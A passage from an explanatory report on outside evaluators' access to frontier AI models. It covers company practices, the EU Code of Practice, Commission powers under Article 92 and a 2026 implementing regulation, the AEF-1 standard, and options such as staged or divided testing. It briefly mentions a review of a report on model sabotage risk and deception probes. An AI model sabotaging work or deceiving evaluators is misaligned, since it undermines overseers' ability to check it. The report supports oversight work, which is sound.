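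Even ordinary access was unreliable, in ways that did not protect the weights. Some companies changed a model during a test, or switched to a compressed or weaker one when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Others set query limits so low that thorough testing was impractical.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison, from November 2025, gives the details by company:

| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Can evaluators publish? |
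|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | an early version, through an API | not given | after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | a version without safety training or filters | two to three weeks | after review, or freely if they test the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | the model with safety filters off | three to five weeks | Google writes the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | a version without safety training or filters | more than five weeks | after company review |
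| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | a version without safety training or filters | not given | freely after release |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | no outside testing mentioned | – | – |

No company in the table reported giving outsiders activations or gradients. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers, and neither Google nor xAI named its evaluators. Most of the companies with outside testers said they didn't keep the testers' prompts, and OpenAI offered this on request where technically feasible. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often wouldn't promise to keep evaluation data out of training. Both accounts may be accurate, since the survey answers probably describe each company's best arrangement.

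Fear of theft could explain a lack of outside testing before Meta and DeepSeek released their models, but not after, because both companies published the weights. Either company may also have used outside testers without saying so.

Some arrangements go further. METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic document on the risk of sabotage by its models, and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Google ran two enclave tests of a small Gemini model in August 2026. But in May 2026, Hurel and colleagues wrote that developers were restricting access for security reasons and that evaluators lacked the information they needed.

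### What the rules require

The Code of Practice is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the institute's comparison of company practices, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models. They must give the evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Examples of access include activations, gradients, logits, raw reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also mustn't undermine a test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

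These terms are much more generous than the practice described above, but they are open to interpretation. The Code gives gradients only as an example of adequate access, so not every evaluator can insist on them. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't concretely define "appropriate" access. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. An owner that offered terms no serious evaluator would accept might try to use the second exception.

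The European Commission has stronger powers. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the law, if the developer's documents don't settle this, or to investigate risks that affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must state its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer that doesn't provide access. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

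The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the servers that host it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, so the comparison with employees now has some legal force in Europe. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, which should prevent the Commission from demanding weights to run a multiple-choice test.

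The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require. This protects the test questions, but it removes one of the owner's main ways to notice theft. If an evaluator's account were hacked during such a test, the owner might not find out. An enclave with a fixed limit on its output would avoid the problem, because the owner wouldn't need to watch the queries.

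The Commission has to assess an expert's information security before appointing them, and it can end the appointment if the protection becomes inadequate. The regulation doesn't set a specific security standard. Developers can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, but they can't veto the appointment. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but it could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, who have worked for the companies whose models they test.

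These powers belong to the Commission. A bank or a private tool maker can't use them to examine a model.

Evaluators have begun to write rules as well. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has published a standard, AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", one of which is enough technical access to assess the property being tested. This principle is useful for detection tools because a file scanner and a deception probe need different kinds of access. But AEF-1 has no legal force, and it doesn't specify when a test needs logits, activations or weights. A standard contract could still save both sides weeks of negotiation.

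In May 2026, researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting document, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes a settled academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny, and that secure infrastructure can provide this access with limited loss of security. It also says that companies have built much less of this infrastructure than is possible, and that the right depth of access for each kind of test is still unresolved. Casper was one of the lead writers, so the document is better evidence of how widely people accept his argument than of whether it is correct.

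### Positions in between

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the model's likely danger. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while a large jump in capability would call for grey-box access. White-box access would be for the most drastic advances, release decisions that depend on the result, or cases where privacy-protecting tools make it safe.

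The models that most need deep testing would also do the most harm if stolen, and owners can't know how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. Evaluators could reduce the second problem by testing in stages, starting with queries and going deeper if they find something worrying or can't rule it out. Containment would have to become stricter at each stage, with tests of the most dangerous models' internals done only on the owner's premises or in an enclave. Staged testing takes longer, though, and an evaluator with five days before a release may never get past the first stage.

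Another option is to match access to the evaluator's security. An evaluator with audited systems and screened staff would get more access than a small research group. The objection is that this favours large or government-backed organisations in a field that already has few evaluators. Testing is expensive even without new security requirements. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the most basic audit they describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. If owners also decide whose security is good enough, they can use that decision to exclude their toughest critics. An independent accreditation body could decide instead. Owners could also provide secured laptops or a room to work in, so that the security of evaluators' own systems would matter less.

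Owners can also divide the work so that no outsider sees everything. One auditor might examine the training records, another might examine the model, and a third might test the filters. This limits what a single leak can reveal and how much know-how any one auditor can take to a competitor. But some faults appear only when the parts work together, such as a jailbreak that gets past the filter because of how the model phrases its answer. To catch these, at least one person would need to see all the findings, which would make that person the obvious target for a thief.

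The industry's position gives companies more discretion. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers, presents outside assessments as a supplement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate". This lets a company skip tests that would reveal too little to justify the burden. It also leaves the decision to the party with the most to lose from a bad result, unless a regulator or a large customer insists on the test.
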